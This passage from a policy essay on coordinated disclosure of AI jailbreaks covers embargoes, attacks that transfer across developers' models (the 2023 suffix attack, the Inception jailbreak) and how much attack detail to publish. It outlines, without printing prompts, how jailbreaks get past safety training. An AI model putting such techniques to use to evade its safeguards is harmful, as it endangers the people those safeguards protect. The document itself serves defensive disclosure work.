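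The comparison with routers works well for deployers, who can also replace a flawed model, but less well for people who want to misuse one, since they would keep the old model on purpose. Routers also wear out eventually, while a file can last indefinitely. But router owners can seldom rewrite their software, whereas a deployer with enough skill can retrain a model or add safeguards without the developer's help.

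An embargo on a flaw in released weights should last as long as people need to prepare, not until there is a fix. Suppose a finder reports a universal jailbreak on 1 June. The developer and finder could agree on 45 days, during which the main hosts add and test a classifier, the model hub prepares a notice and the developer checks its unreleased models. They would publish on 16 July even if the successor model was not ready, because releasing it would not remove the flaw from existing copies.

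The value of secrecy in the meantime depends on the flaw. Casper and colleagues say that people have already fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable their safeguards. Anyone who can download one of these gains little from a jailbreak prompt for the original model. Secrecy matters more if the prompt also works on closed models, or if the flaw is a backdoor, because attackers could use its trigger against deployers who have not yet switched models. The exact method for extracting someone's personal details should probably stay secret permanently, because that person could not remove them even with advance notice.

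### The argument that openness makes flaws easier to fix

Supporters of released weights argue that openness also helps people find and mitigate flaws. Tse and colleagues note that outsiders can examine a released model directly, check the developer's claims about it and use the same tools as an attacker. Some safety research requires access to the weights and cannot be done through an API. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, enabled independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. Developers of closed models often adopt safeguards from such work.

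Zingg and colleagues doubt the comparison with open-source software, because weights have no faulty line of code that a reader can find and correct. They accept the comparison for the code that prepares data and runs the model. For the weights, they argue that openness helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, but defenders lack a cheap and reliable way to repair them.

This objection is strong for jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one remaining copy. It is weaker for flaws that harm the people running the model. A hospital that finds a prompt injection in its own copy can test a fix the same day and share it with other hospitals, while a hospital using a closed model must wait for the developer. The permanence of released weights can also protect deployers from having a model they depend on suddenly withdrawn, as happened to users of Claude Fable 5.

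### Testing before release

The ordinary sequence of report, fix and publication still works before a developer releases the weights, because the developer has the only copy and can change it or decide not to release it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers try to remove their model's safeguards and measure what it can do, since attackers will do the same. They also want outside auditors to have full access to the weights at this stage. Testing only through prompts would show how the model behaves with its safeguards in place, and a modified copy may behave very differently.

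Developers can also release a model in stages. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, gave vetted security partners first access to GLM-5.3. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example, but several of them work for Z.AI, and they do not say what the partners found or whether Z.AI changed the weights as a result.

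During the API stage, finders can report flaws while the developer can still correct every copy. The developer could make this stage more useful by announcing a minimum testing period, accepting reports from people who aren't its partners, and promising not to publish the weights while a severe report is unresolved. Some findings would still come too late for a simple fix. If testers discover that a model has learned dangerous biology, filtering the training data would mean retraining the model from scratch, and it may be cheaper to keep the weights private and offer the model only through the API.

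## Coordinating several developers when one attack works on all their models

A developer that receives a jailbreak report can fix only its own model, but the same jailbreak may also work on its competitors' models. In Carnegie Mellon University's account of the FLARE-AI tool, Lauren McIlvenny, an adviser on it, says finders often report an AI flaw to a single vendor without checking whether others share it. The other developers then stay exposed without knowing it, possibly for as long as the first keeps the report confidential.

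### Why attacks transfer

An attack developed on one model transfers if it also works on others. This happens often because competing language models are similar. They learn from overlapping collections of web pages, books and code, and developers then train them in similar ways to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If the examples in refusal training are mostly direct requests, several models may fail to recognise the same harmful request when it is phrased indirectly. Some developers also train on answers from another company's model, which can pass on its weaknesses.

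An attack is most likely to transfer between models derived from the same base model. A company that fine-tunes a released model starts with weights that contain the flaw, and its own training may or may not remove it.

Some kinds of attack rarely transfer between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues found that images optimised to jailbreak certain models almost never worked on others, unless the models shared nearly all their training. Jailbreaks in ordinary language seem to transfer better, probably because they depend more on how models interpret instructions than on the exact values of the weights.

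### The suffix attack of July 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Zou, Wang and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration of an attack transferring between models. Their software searched for strings of characters that made a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The search needed access to a model's weights, so the team ran it on Vicuna, a small open model, and then tried the strings on commercial models.

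The strings got GPT-3.5 to answer nearly nine in ten harmful requests, GPT-4 about half, Google's PaLM 2 two-thirds, and Claude 2 only about 2%. The team counted a request as answered if any of several strings worked, so the rates for a single string would have been lower. They suggested that OpenAI's models were more vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

Before publishing "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models", the researchers told the companies behind the closed models. The companies blocked the attack strings in the paper, but the researchers also released their code, which could generate new ones. They argued that the method was simple enough for any dedicated group to discover. A longer embargo would have given the companies more time, but nobody had a general fix.

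### From one report to a shared date

Suppose a finder discovers a universal jailbreak in one company's chatbot and suspects that it works elsewhere. The process then has six steps:

1. **Test for transfer.** Send the same few questions to each model several times, in a new conversation each time.
2. **List who is affected.** Include developers, the main hosts of any affected released weights, and deployers with their own safeguards.
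3. **Choose a route.** Contact the developers directly or ask a coordinator to do it.
4. **Notify everyone on the same day.** Give each recipient the same evidence and the same proposed terms.
5. **Set one publication date.** State what would justify moving it.
6. **Plan for silence.** Say at the start that a missing reply will not delay publication.

As with a retest after a fix, a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model resists the attack. After ten failures in a row, the attack's success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. The finder should therefore warn a developer even if its model resisted a brief test, and say how brief the test was.

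Testing may also be risky for the finder, because one developer's safe harbor does not cover experiments on another's model. A finder who lacks permission to test a model can send a warning marked "untested" and let each developer check its own model. The finder can limit the spread of the prompt by sending a general description first, and the full evidence once the recipient has accepted the embargo and provided a secure channel.

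Contacting developers directly is usually quicker if there are only two or three and the finder has a working contact at each. A coordinator is more useful when there are many developers, some do not answer, or the finder wants to remain anonymous. A coordinator can also tell each developer that others have received the report, which makes it harder to dismiss than a message from a stranger.

Notifying all the developers on the same day matters because otherwise the first to receive the report may be protected weeks before its competitors.

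Even when developers agree on a shared publication date, the developer of a hosted model can protect its users by installing its own fix as soon as it is ready. Outsiders might notice if a familiar jailbreak suddenly stopped working, but they would not see any new code that explained the flaw.

### Developers that do not answer

A developer may fail to answer because its report inbox is badly staffed, which may be why Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply after sending xAI a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that silence may also be deliberate. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. On that reasoning, a developer is legally safer if it never acknowledges a report.

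In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI retreated from its support after a public backlash. The testimony shows that liability mattered to OpenAI, but not that OpenAI or any other developer ignored a jailbreak report because of it. Ignoring a report could also hurt a developer in court, since whoever reported the jailbreak would have a dated copy.

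If a developer doesn't reply, the finder should try another channel and then a coordinator. On the agreed date, the other developers can publish a notice that omits the working prompt. Waiting indefinitely would let the least responsive developer decide when the public learns that everyone else's models are vulnerable, but publishing the prompt would endanger people who aren't responsible for that developer's failure to reply.

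### How long secrecy can hold

A simple formula shows how quickly more parties and more time make a leak likely. If n parties know about a flaw, and each has a chance p of leaking it in any month, the chance that it stays secret for t months is:

P(secret) = (1 − p)^(nt)

The formula assumes that all parties are equally careful and that leaks are independent. For a leak chance of 1% a month, it gives these results:

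| Informed parties | Secret after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 91% | 83% |
| 8 | 92% | 79% | 62% |
| 20 | 82% | 55% | 30% |

The 1% is an illustration, since there are no good figures for how often jailbreak reports leak. The table still shows that leaving out one developer does little to prevent a leak. With nine parties instead of eight, the chance of keeping the secret for three months falls from 79% to 76%. That small added risk is worth taking to warn a company whose model may have millions of users.

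The formula omits the chance that someone outside the embargo finds the same jailbreak independently. If that chance is q a month, the probability that nobody else learns of the flaw is (1 − p)^(nt) × (1 − q)^t. With eight parties, p at 1% and q at 10%, this probability is 57% after three months. Telling only four parties would raise it to 65%, but halving the embargo to six weeks would raise it to 76%. When rediscovery is likely, it is therefore better to shorten the embargo than to limit how many parties are told.

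Publishing sooner is difficult if the group waits for everyone, because the slowest developer sets the date. Suppose eight developers each have an 80% chance of finishing a fix within 45 days. If they work independently, the chance that all eight finish in time is only 17%. Even if each has a 95% chance, the group will miss the date about one time in three.

A fixed date avoids this problem, as long as the group agrees beforehand on narrow grounds for an extension. For example, a developer might get two more weeks if it is testing a fix, but not if it hasn't assigned anyone to work on one. The extension should also depend on how much harm the jailbreak could do, since a short delay is easier to justify for a jailbreak that elicits help with weapons than for one that elicits insults.

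### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

Meltdown and Spectre were processor flaws that could let a program read data belonging to other programs. They affected chips from several manufacturers, so almost every operating system developer and cloud provider needed to respond. Google's Project Zero, a security research team, told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws in June 2017. Other researchers found them independently that year. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but had to publish on 3 January, after journalists and outside programmers began working out the flaws from changes to Linux, an open-source operating system.

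The secret lasted about seven months, a long time for so many organisations. If there had been 20 of them, each with a 1% monthly chance of leaking, the formula would have given a 24% chance that none leaked in that time. But the embargo also excluded people who could have helped. CERT/CC learned of the flaws when the public did, and first advised replacing the affected processors. It soon changed its advice to installing updates.

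AI developers should not need seven months for most jailbreaks. The makers of chips, operating systems and cloud services had to make their fixes work together, and Linux programmers had to work partly in public. A developer that hosts its own model can change its safeguards alone and in private. But a jailbreak fix may only reduce the attack's success rate, whereas a processor update could permanently block a known route of attack. That makes it harder to tell when every participant has finished, which is another reason to set the disclosure date in advance.

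### Inception, from 2025 to 2026

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) coordinated the reporting of two transferable jailbreaks in spring 2025. David Kuzsmar (also spelt Kuszmar) reported one, which he called Inception, and Jacob Liddle reported the other. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. It lists all of these except Meta AI as affected by Liddle's jailbreak. Almost identical wording worked on every service.

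The developers did not get equal notice before CERT/CC published on 25 April.

| Developer | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 |
| X | 8 April | 17 |

The note gives no reason for the later notification dates and has no entry for Microsoft, although it lists Copilot as affected. X had only a third as long as OpenAI to respond. When all developers share one publication date, notifying one of them late reduces its time to respond just as a shorter embargo would.

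CERT/CC writes that various vendors sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but the note includes only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek called Inception a traditional jailbreak and denied that it was a vulnerability in the model's architecture. It also said the model had made up the apparently leaked system prompts in the report. The note accordingly lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, although its description includes DeepSeek among the services on which Inception works. The status column in such a notice may therefore reflect how a developer defines a vulnerability rather than a test result.

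CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but considered the risk greater because so many services shared them. An attacker blocked by one service can move to another, so fixing one of eight vulnerable services may protect almost nobody.

Kuzsmar later described his work in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), a summary of that article, reports that his attacks worked on nearly all major language models and that he wants slower deployment and more safety research. By then he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute had seven jailbreaks, according to *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek news site iGuRu.gr. Claude was vulnerable to two of them, which Anthropic marked as resolved after he reported them.

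iGuRu.gr reports that he tried Inception again a few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and found that exactly the same prompts worked on Claude. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) dates the first day of trading to Thursday 19 November, which puts the test in the middle of that month. He also says that Anthropic did not respond to his reports.

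This is the finder's own account. The claim is plausible because Anthropic has released several models since 2025, and a new model or a configuration error can undo an earlier fix. If the same prompts do work again, the failure is more serious than missing a new variation, because the developer already had the prompts and could have rerun them before each release.

No one was clearly responsible for checking whether the attack still worked. CERT/CC last revised its note on 29 April 2025, four days after publishing it. A coordinator could ask every affected developer to retest at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months and after each new model. The coordinator could then add the results to the notice.

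### A jailbreak that its finder withholds

The pseudonymous researcher Pliny, famous for posting jailbreaks online, has claimed to have one that works on all major models but has withheld it. Keeping a working prompt off the internet protects the public from people who would copy it. But developers can't fix a method they haven't seen, and someone else may find it. Outsiders also can't tell whether it works broadly on every model or only on a few requests to each.

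A finder who claims to have a jailbreak that works on several developers' models can prove part of that claim without releasing the prompt. They can add random characters to the prompt, hash the combined text and publish only the hash. If they later reveal the prompt and the added characters, anyone can confirm that they had the prompt when they published the hash. The hash does not prove that the jailbreak works, so a coordinator would have to test the prompt privately on the named models. The coordinator could then announce the result and pass the prompt to the developers.

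### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers can also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its member companies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it routinely to share jailbreaks and the data needed to block them. They compare this to sharing crash data from autonomous vehicles.

The agreement could reduce one harm of bounty secrecy. A finder bound by an NDA may be unable to warn a second developer, but the developer that runs the bounty can share what it has learned. It also knows whom to contact at a competitor and can explain which fix worked. However, the developer then decides whether to warn others, and the finder may never learn whether it did.

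The other limitation is that some developers are not members. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which ran three of the eight services that CERT/CC listed as affected by Inception, were outside the Forum in April 2025. An attacker needs only one capable model that remains vulnerable, so members would have had to warn non-members too to close off the attack.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public figures on how much members use the agreement. Useful figures would include the number of jailbreaks shared, the median time between a report and the first warning to another member, and the percentage of warnings that led to a fix. The Forum could publish these figures without naming a company or describing an attack.

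### Antitrust

Competition law limits what rival companies may agree among themselves, but it leaves room for this kind of cooperation. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished sharing technical details of threats from sharing prices and business plans.

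The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats and defences. The exemption is a weak basis for a permanent system because Congress let the act lapse in autumn 2025 and then extended it only briefly. It also may not cover every jailbreak. A prompt that makes an agent leak a customer's files looks like a cyber threat, but one that obtains a recipe for a toxin may not.

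Developers can lower the legal risk by sharing only the attack, the affected models, the severity and possible fixes. Agreeing on a date for a joint notice is much safer than agreeing on when to launch products, what to charge or which lawful requests every model should refuse. Excluding competitors also carries legal risk. If the largest developers warned only one another about an attack, a smaller company could argue that they had used safety information to disadvantage it.

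### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a third-party organisation that would coordinate jailbreak reports for the whole industry. It would accept reports all year, grade them on one scale with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would pay finders a bounty, help them publish under their own names, and release statistics on how frequent and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model took to fix.

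The main benefit of a clearinghouse is that the finder would no longer have to persuade each developer separately. The clearinghouse could also test whether an attack works on other participants' models, with every participant's permission, which would remove much of the legal risk for the finder. FLARE-AI and CERT/CC already provide part of this service, but they do not pay bounties or host attack data for training classifiers.

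The proposal includes identity checks for everyone who submits a report. These make sense for people who receive money or access to other finders' attacks. They are harder to justify for someone who only wants to give a warning, since some finders will stay silent if they cannot remain anonymous. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous warnings and require a name only for payment.

Participating developers would fund the bounty, so the clearinghouse would depend on the companies whose failures it publishes. Companies could reduce this conflict of interest by making multi-year contributions that they could not withdraw after an unfavourable finding. Public money is another option, and CERT/CC's notice on Inception names the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as its sponsor. With government funding, finders, particularly those outside the United States, would instead worry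 about what officials might do with a working attack.

A clearinghouse should pay larger bounties for attacks that affect more developers, and each affected developer could contribute a share. OpenAI already pays up to $50,000 for a biological jailbreak of its own models, and an attack that works on eight developers' models is a more valuable finding.

Telling governments about all the affected models at once could make their response fairer. Amazon's report in June 2026 covered only Anthropic's models. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, the resulting restriction required Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If officials had results for every major model, they would be less likely to single out the developer named in the first report. But they might restrict several models at once, and developers who feared that would have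 a reason not to take part.

### One store of working attacks

A clearinghouse that stored every jailbreak would be an obvious target for criminals and foreign intelligence services. A single theft could give them attacks on every participating developer's models, including attacks that nobody had defended against yet.

When an attack works on several developers' models, keeping a copy at each developer may be no safer than keeping one central copy. Suppose eight developers each hold the same prompt and each has a 1% chance a year of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 8%, and a leaked copy would work against all eight developers' models. A clearinghouse that sends out the prompt and keeps its own copy raises the chance to about 9%. If developers instead tested their models inside the clearinghouse's system and took away only the results, there would be one copy to protect.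 Whether that is safer depends on how much harder attackers would try to steal the central copy.

Some developers will need the prompts themselves to train a classifier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearinghouse could host shared datasets securely, and it could let developers train on them there without downloading them. It should delete the harmful answers once specialists have graded them.

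Deleting the prompts after a fix would shrink the store, but nobody could use them to check whether an old attack worked again. The clearinghouse could instead move them to encrypted storage with no network connection and require two people to approve each use. Before a participant released a new model, staff would run the old attacks against it and report only which ones worked.

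## Deciding when and how much to publish

After telling the affected developers about a flaw, the finder still has to decide when to publish and how much detail to include. Many people who find flaws in AI models are machine-learning researchers, who usually publish quickly and in full. They post a preprint, a public draft that has not yet passed peer review, to show that they had the idea first, and they release their code so that others can repeat the experiment. Security researchers also value replication, but they expect to wait for a fix before publishing.

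Preprints are so common that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, includes an option for them in its 2026 paper template. The option adds the authors' names, and they can share the draft as they like, provided they don't name the conference. A team that waits 90 days for a developer may therefore see another team post the same jailbreak and get the credit. While it waits, the team could publish a hash of its paper, as a finder can with a withheld prompt, but the hash would only prove that it had the result by then.

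### What conferences require

In its code of ethics, NeurIPS tells authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. It also asks for enough information to reproduce the results, which for a jailbreak may mean the prompt itself. Following the owner's procedures works well if they are reasonable, but many developers have none for jailbreaks, and some bounty terms forbid publication indefinitely.

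Enforcement depends largely on the ordinary reviewers. According to NeurIPS (2026), they should consider the code of ethics as well as technical merit, and can flag a paper for a second review by ethics specialists. The specialists do not decide whether to accept the paper.

USENIX, which runs one of the main security conferences, set stricter rules for its 2026 Security Symposium. It expected researchers to report a vulnerability to those responsible as soon as they discovered it, and to state whom they had told and what happened. It could reject a paper if the researchers had told nobody before submitting it, unless they convincingly explained why waiting was better for users or the public. It suggested reporting widespread flaws through a coordinator.

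For 2026, USENIX also made acceptance conditional on authors sharing their code and data or explaining why they could not. One acceptable reason was to stop attackers from using a method before defences were in place.

For 2027, USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional, though it strongly encourages one and can still reject papers on ethical grounds. Its preliminary call refers authors to the 2026 ethics guidelines but doesn't repeat the disclosure rule.

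The conference timetable can serve as an embargo. Authors who submitted to the USENIX symposium's first 2027 cycle on 25 August 2026 must deliver their final papers by 14 January 2027, and USENIX publishes them after that. A developer notified on the day of submission would have at least 142 days before USENIX published the paper. Authors can also ask USENIX to hold an accepted paper until the symposium opens on 11 August, almost a year after submission. But USENIX lets authors post a preprint during review, so the developer gets this time only if they don't post one.

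Nobody appears to have published a count of how often papers on attacking AI models report notifying the developers. The 2026 USENIX rule would make such a count fairly easy, because it required authors to describe their disclosures. When that description belongs in an optional appendix, authors who don't mention disclosure may have told nobody or may only have left the information out. Older papers are also harder to judge because some authors may have had nowhere obvious to report. Piao and colleagues found that vendors clarified their rules on AI flaws only after academics had begun studying them.

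### How a deadline changes a developer's choices

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how long a software embargo should last. In their model, a body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, sets the embargo and publishes the vulnerability when it ends, while the vendor decides when to release a patch. Because the vendor doesn't bear all the harm that attacks cause its customers, it tends to release the patch later than would be best for society. The public body can shorten the embargo to get the patch released sooner. Arora and colleagues also found that a longer embargo does not always lead to a better patch.

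A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a patch that takes t weeks costs k/t to develop, because rushing is expensive, and attackers cause harm at a rate of a per week until it arrives. If the vendor bears a share s of the harm, its total cost is:

k/t + s × a × t

The best time for the vendor is t = √(k/(s × a)), where s is the share of the harm it bears. Society bears all the harm, so the best time for society is √(k/a). If k is 16, a is 1 and the vendor bears a quarter of the harm, the vendor will take eight weeks when four would be best for society.

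Now suppose the finder will publish after four weeks, and publication will multiply the weekly harm by ten. Taking a fifth week would save the vendor 0.8 in development costs but add 2.5 to the harm it bears, so it finishes on the deadline.

The threat of publication is much weaker when most victims are outsiders, as they would be if someone used a jailbreak to build a weapon. If the developer bears only 1% of the harm, it will take 40 weeks to release a fix without a deadline and about 13 with one. But almost nine of those 13 weeks come after publication, when attacks do ten times as much harm per week, so the deadline raises the total harm from 40 units to about 90.

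These numbers are only an illustration, and the model leaves out the developer's reputation. Bad publicity can pressure a developer even if the finder doesn't publish a working prompt. A finder who announces only that a dangerous jailbreak exists can therefore keep much of the pressure of a deadline while giving attackers far less help.

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found evidence in 2010 that publication speeds up software patches. Using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, they estimated that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. They measured the effect of publication itself, which may differ from the effect of a deadline the vendor can still meet.

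There seems to be no comparable study of AI developers. Anthropic produced a new classifier little more than two weeks after the US government restricted Fable 5, but a government restriction puts much more pressure on a developer than a finder's deadline does.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing their publication rules from software security. In 2019 OpenAI had initially withheld the weights of its largest GPT-2 language models, then released them in stages, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics also compared the release to software disclosure. Aaron Gokaslan, who had published his own version of GPT-2 with another master's student, pointed out that software embargoes often last only about a month, while OpenAI's delay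 lasted several.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the effect of publication depends on who can use the information and whether they would have obtained it anyway. Publication helps attackers most when they can apply a technique but not discover it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how easily that solution can reach everyone who needs it.

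Software does well on these tests because vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the vulnerability, and automatic updates distribute it. Physical locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems by hand.

Misuse of AI can be even harder to defend against, because it may exploit useful social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. No patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

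This argument applies only partly to a jailbreak of a hosted model, because one company controls the product. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves say that a fix is easier to spread when someone can impose it centrally, as on a website. OpenAI, for example, fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and users did not have to install anything.

Fixes for hosted models often leave some versions of a jailbreak working, and publishing the method shows attackers where to look for them. Waiting for a fix still makes publication safer, but how much safer depends on whether the fix also stops new variations. Released weights are more like locks than hosted models are, because old copies keep the flaw.

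Another way to assess the risk is to ask how easily attackers could find the flaw themselves. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game between software vendors, users and a hacker, in which disclosure can be the best policy only if searching for unknown vulnerabilities takes the hacker little effort. The game's vendor discloses a vulnerability by releasing an update, and users then decide whether to install it. Users of a hosted model don't make that decision, so the result does not apply directly to hosted models.

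The effort needed to find a jailbreak still matters. FAR.AI's tests suggest that a universal jailbreak is much harder to find for Claude Fable 5 than for Grok 4.5, so publishing a working prompt for Fable 5 would save an attacker far more effort.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to withhold a result should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Researchers often argue that withholding a result is pointless because someone else will soon publish it, but if every team publishes for that reason, nobody gets the benefit of waiting.

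### How much to publish

A finder can publish some parts of a discovery and withhold others. The table covers cases where the affected developers have already received the full report privately, so "defenders" means deployers, smaller developers and others the finder has not contacted.

| What the finder releases | What defenders lose | What replicators lose | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
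| Full method, prompts and code | Nothing | Nothing | A working attack |
| Method without prompts | Ready-made examples for testing and training classifiers | The ability to repeat the exact test | A technique they still have to apply |
| Results only | The details they need to test their own systems | Any direct way to check the claim | Knowledge that an attack exists |
| Paper first, code later | Early access to testing tools | Time | The method now and easy use of it later |
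| Private notice to governments | Everything, unless officials pass it on | Everything | Nothing, unless it leaks |

For most jailbreaks, a sensible default is to publish the method without the prompts once the developer has fixed the vulnerability. Other researchers can then study why the technique works and test it with their own prompts. The finder can send the original prompts to developers and researchers who ask for them and can prove who they are. For several months, the team behind Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, similarly required researchers to email them to get the larger version's weights, which the team later released openly.

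This approach fails when the method is so simple that describing it reveals the prompt. If a jailbreak consists of phrasing a request in a particular way, anyone who reads a description of the phrasing can use it. The finder should then publish only the results for as long as the jailbreak is dangerous.

Withholding prompts does little good if the finder releases software that generates them, as the team behind the 2023 suffix attack did. Shevlane and Dafoe note that code especially helps less capable attackers, since more capable ones can often recreate it from the paper.

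Publishing only the results can help governments and customers. A finder could state which models a jailbreak affected, how many of the test questions it worked on, and when the developer received the report and fixed the problem. But readers would have to trust the finder. After Amazon's report on Fable 5, most outsiders had not seen the evidence, so they could not judge whether it justified the government's response.

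Peer review can provide a partial check. For 2027, USENIX asks authors to submit their code and data to reviewers where possible, including material they will not make public, and requires reviewers to keep it confidential. Reviewers could then confirm that an attack works without it being published. They don't need the dangerous answers, and a developer or coordinator with suitable security would be a better choice to test a weapons jailbreak.

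Delaying the release of code is a compromise between replication and safety. Shostack, in *Towards an Economic Analysis of Disclosure*, suggests that software disclosure rules could have ended with the release of exploit code and test cases 90 days after the patch. If the same rule applied to a model, a finder might report a jailbreak on 1 March, see it fixed on 22 March, publish a paper without prompts on 31 March and release the code on 20 June.

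Waiting ninety days before publishing gives software users time to install a patch, but users of a hosted model get the fix as soon as the provider deploys it. Publication of the exploit code should therefore wait for evidence that the fix works, such as a retest in which it blocks new variations of the attack. Even then, old prompts can start working again, as the finder of Inception says his did.

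A private notice to governments works best alongside one of the other choices. It lets officials prepare for a threat that would be unsafe to describe publicly, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to allow it. But it doesn't help other researchers check the result, and it leaves customers unaware that the model they use has the flaw.

### Default publication windows

The *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* from Mindgard, an AI security company, is useful because it is adapted to AI systems. Mindgard accepts filters and changed system prompts as fixes, but may not close a case if a slightly reworded prompt gets past them. It will consider giving developers more time to retrain a model if they protect users in the meantime. The policy gives two different deadlines, 90 days in the overview and 30 days in the detailed timeline.

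The proposed windows below start when the finder sends a complete report to a suitable contact.

| Situation | Notice before publication | What to publish | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer expects to fix the flaw | 30 days, extendable to 90 if work is progressing and interim protection is in place | Method first, then code after a successful retest | Mindgard for 30 days and extensions; Longpre and colleagues for 90 days |
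| No fix is possible | As long as hosts and deployers need to prepare, for example 45 days | Results and protective advice | Shevlane and Dafoe for the principle, but not the number |
| Attackers already use the flaw | A few days at most | Advice that people can act on immediately | Mindgard and CERT/CC for acting sooner, but not the number |
| The developer does not respond | 30 days and at least three attempts, then a coordinator | Results only, if the flaw is dangerous | Mindgard for the timing, but not the limit on detail |

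Thirty days is a reasonable starting point for a hosted model because developers have often changed safeguards within days or weeks, which leaves time to retest the fix. Ninety days should be the limit for ordinary cases, since Longpre and colleagues call it the usual period and the researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023 gave OpenAI that long. An extension should depend on evidence of progress, such as a classifier ready for testing. Mindgard generally extends its deadline by up to 30 days at a time and can renew the extension if progress continues.

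If no fix is possible, the finder may need to keep the working prompt private permanently. USENIX tells researchers that sometimes the most ethical course is not to publish at all. Withholding publication would be appropriate for a technique whose description alone would substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

When attackers are already using a flaw, the response should depend on who can protect themselves. If attackers are using prompt injection to steal customers' files, deployers need an early warning so they can disconnect the model from those files. If someone is using a jailbreak to plan an attack, an immediate public warning gives potential victims little to act on and may attract more attackers. In that case, the finder should alert the developer and the relevant authorities and publish details later. Mindgard's policy allows for limited defensive guidance in urgent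 cases while the company continues to work with the vendor.

Mindgard asks developers to acknowledge a report within seven days. If nobody replies after at least three attempts by several methods over 30 days or more, it treats the developer as non-responsive and proceeds towards publication. It may also bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Its notices normally include guidance on reproducing the flaw, which would be too much detail to publish about an unfixed jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons.

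### Publishing without the developer's consent

If publication always required the developer's consent, a developer could hide a flaw indefinitely by refusing to answer. Customers would keep choosing the model without knowing about the flaw, and governments could not tell whether voluntary safeguards were working. Someone else might also find the flaw and exploit it while the finder waited.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that finders who lose confidence in the process may publish anyway, for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick fix. They cite an independent researcher's public disclosure of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as an example of what can happen when vendors make excessive legal threats or break good-faith commitments. A predictable right to publish could prevent some of these disputes by giving finders a reason to wait.

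The case against publishing is strongest for dangerous jailbreaks, because attackers could use them to harm people who aren't responsible for anything the developer did wrong. The finder may misjudge the risk because they can't see how many other products share the flaw or how close the developer is to a fix. By publishing, the finder can also lose the protection of a developer's safe harbor or breach a non-disclosure agreement.

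Much of this conflict disappears if the developer can object to details but not to publication of the basic facts. For example, after xAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report, he and Gleave publicly described the kind of answer his jailbreak had produced, but not how to obtain it. This informed readers that xAI had apparently ignored a serious report without giving attackers the technique. A coordinator could have strengthened the claim by testing the jailbreak privately.

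Publishing in full without the developer's consent is easier to justify when a working prompt is already circulating widely and defenders need it to test their systems, or when the jailbreak produces nothing dangerous. In either case, the finder should send the developer the planned text a week in advance, or sooner if attacks are under way. The developer could then correct mistakes and prepare its users, but could not postpone publication simply by objecting.

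## Telling the businesses and people who use the model

A public notice about a flaw doesn't reach everyone the flaw affects. A hospital that offers patients a chatbot may not follow AI research or know which company's model the chatbot uses, and the patients know even less. Both depend on others to pass on the warning.

### Where a warning stops

Suppose a developer sells access to its model through a cloud platform. A software vendor uses that access to build an assistant that explains medical letters, and a hospital offers the assistant to its patients. A warning from the developer has to pass through the cloud platform, the vendor and the hospital before it reaches a patient.

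| Who has the warning | Who needs it next | Why it may stop there |
|---|---|---|
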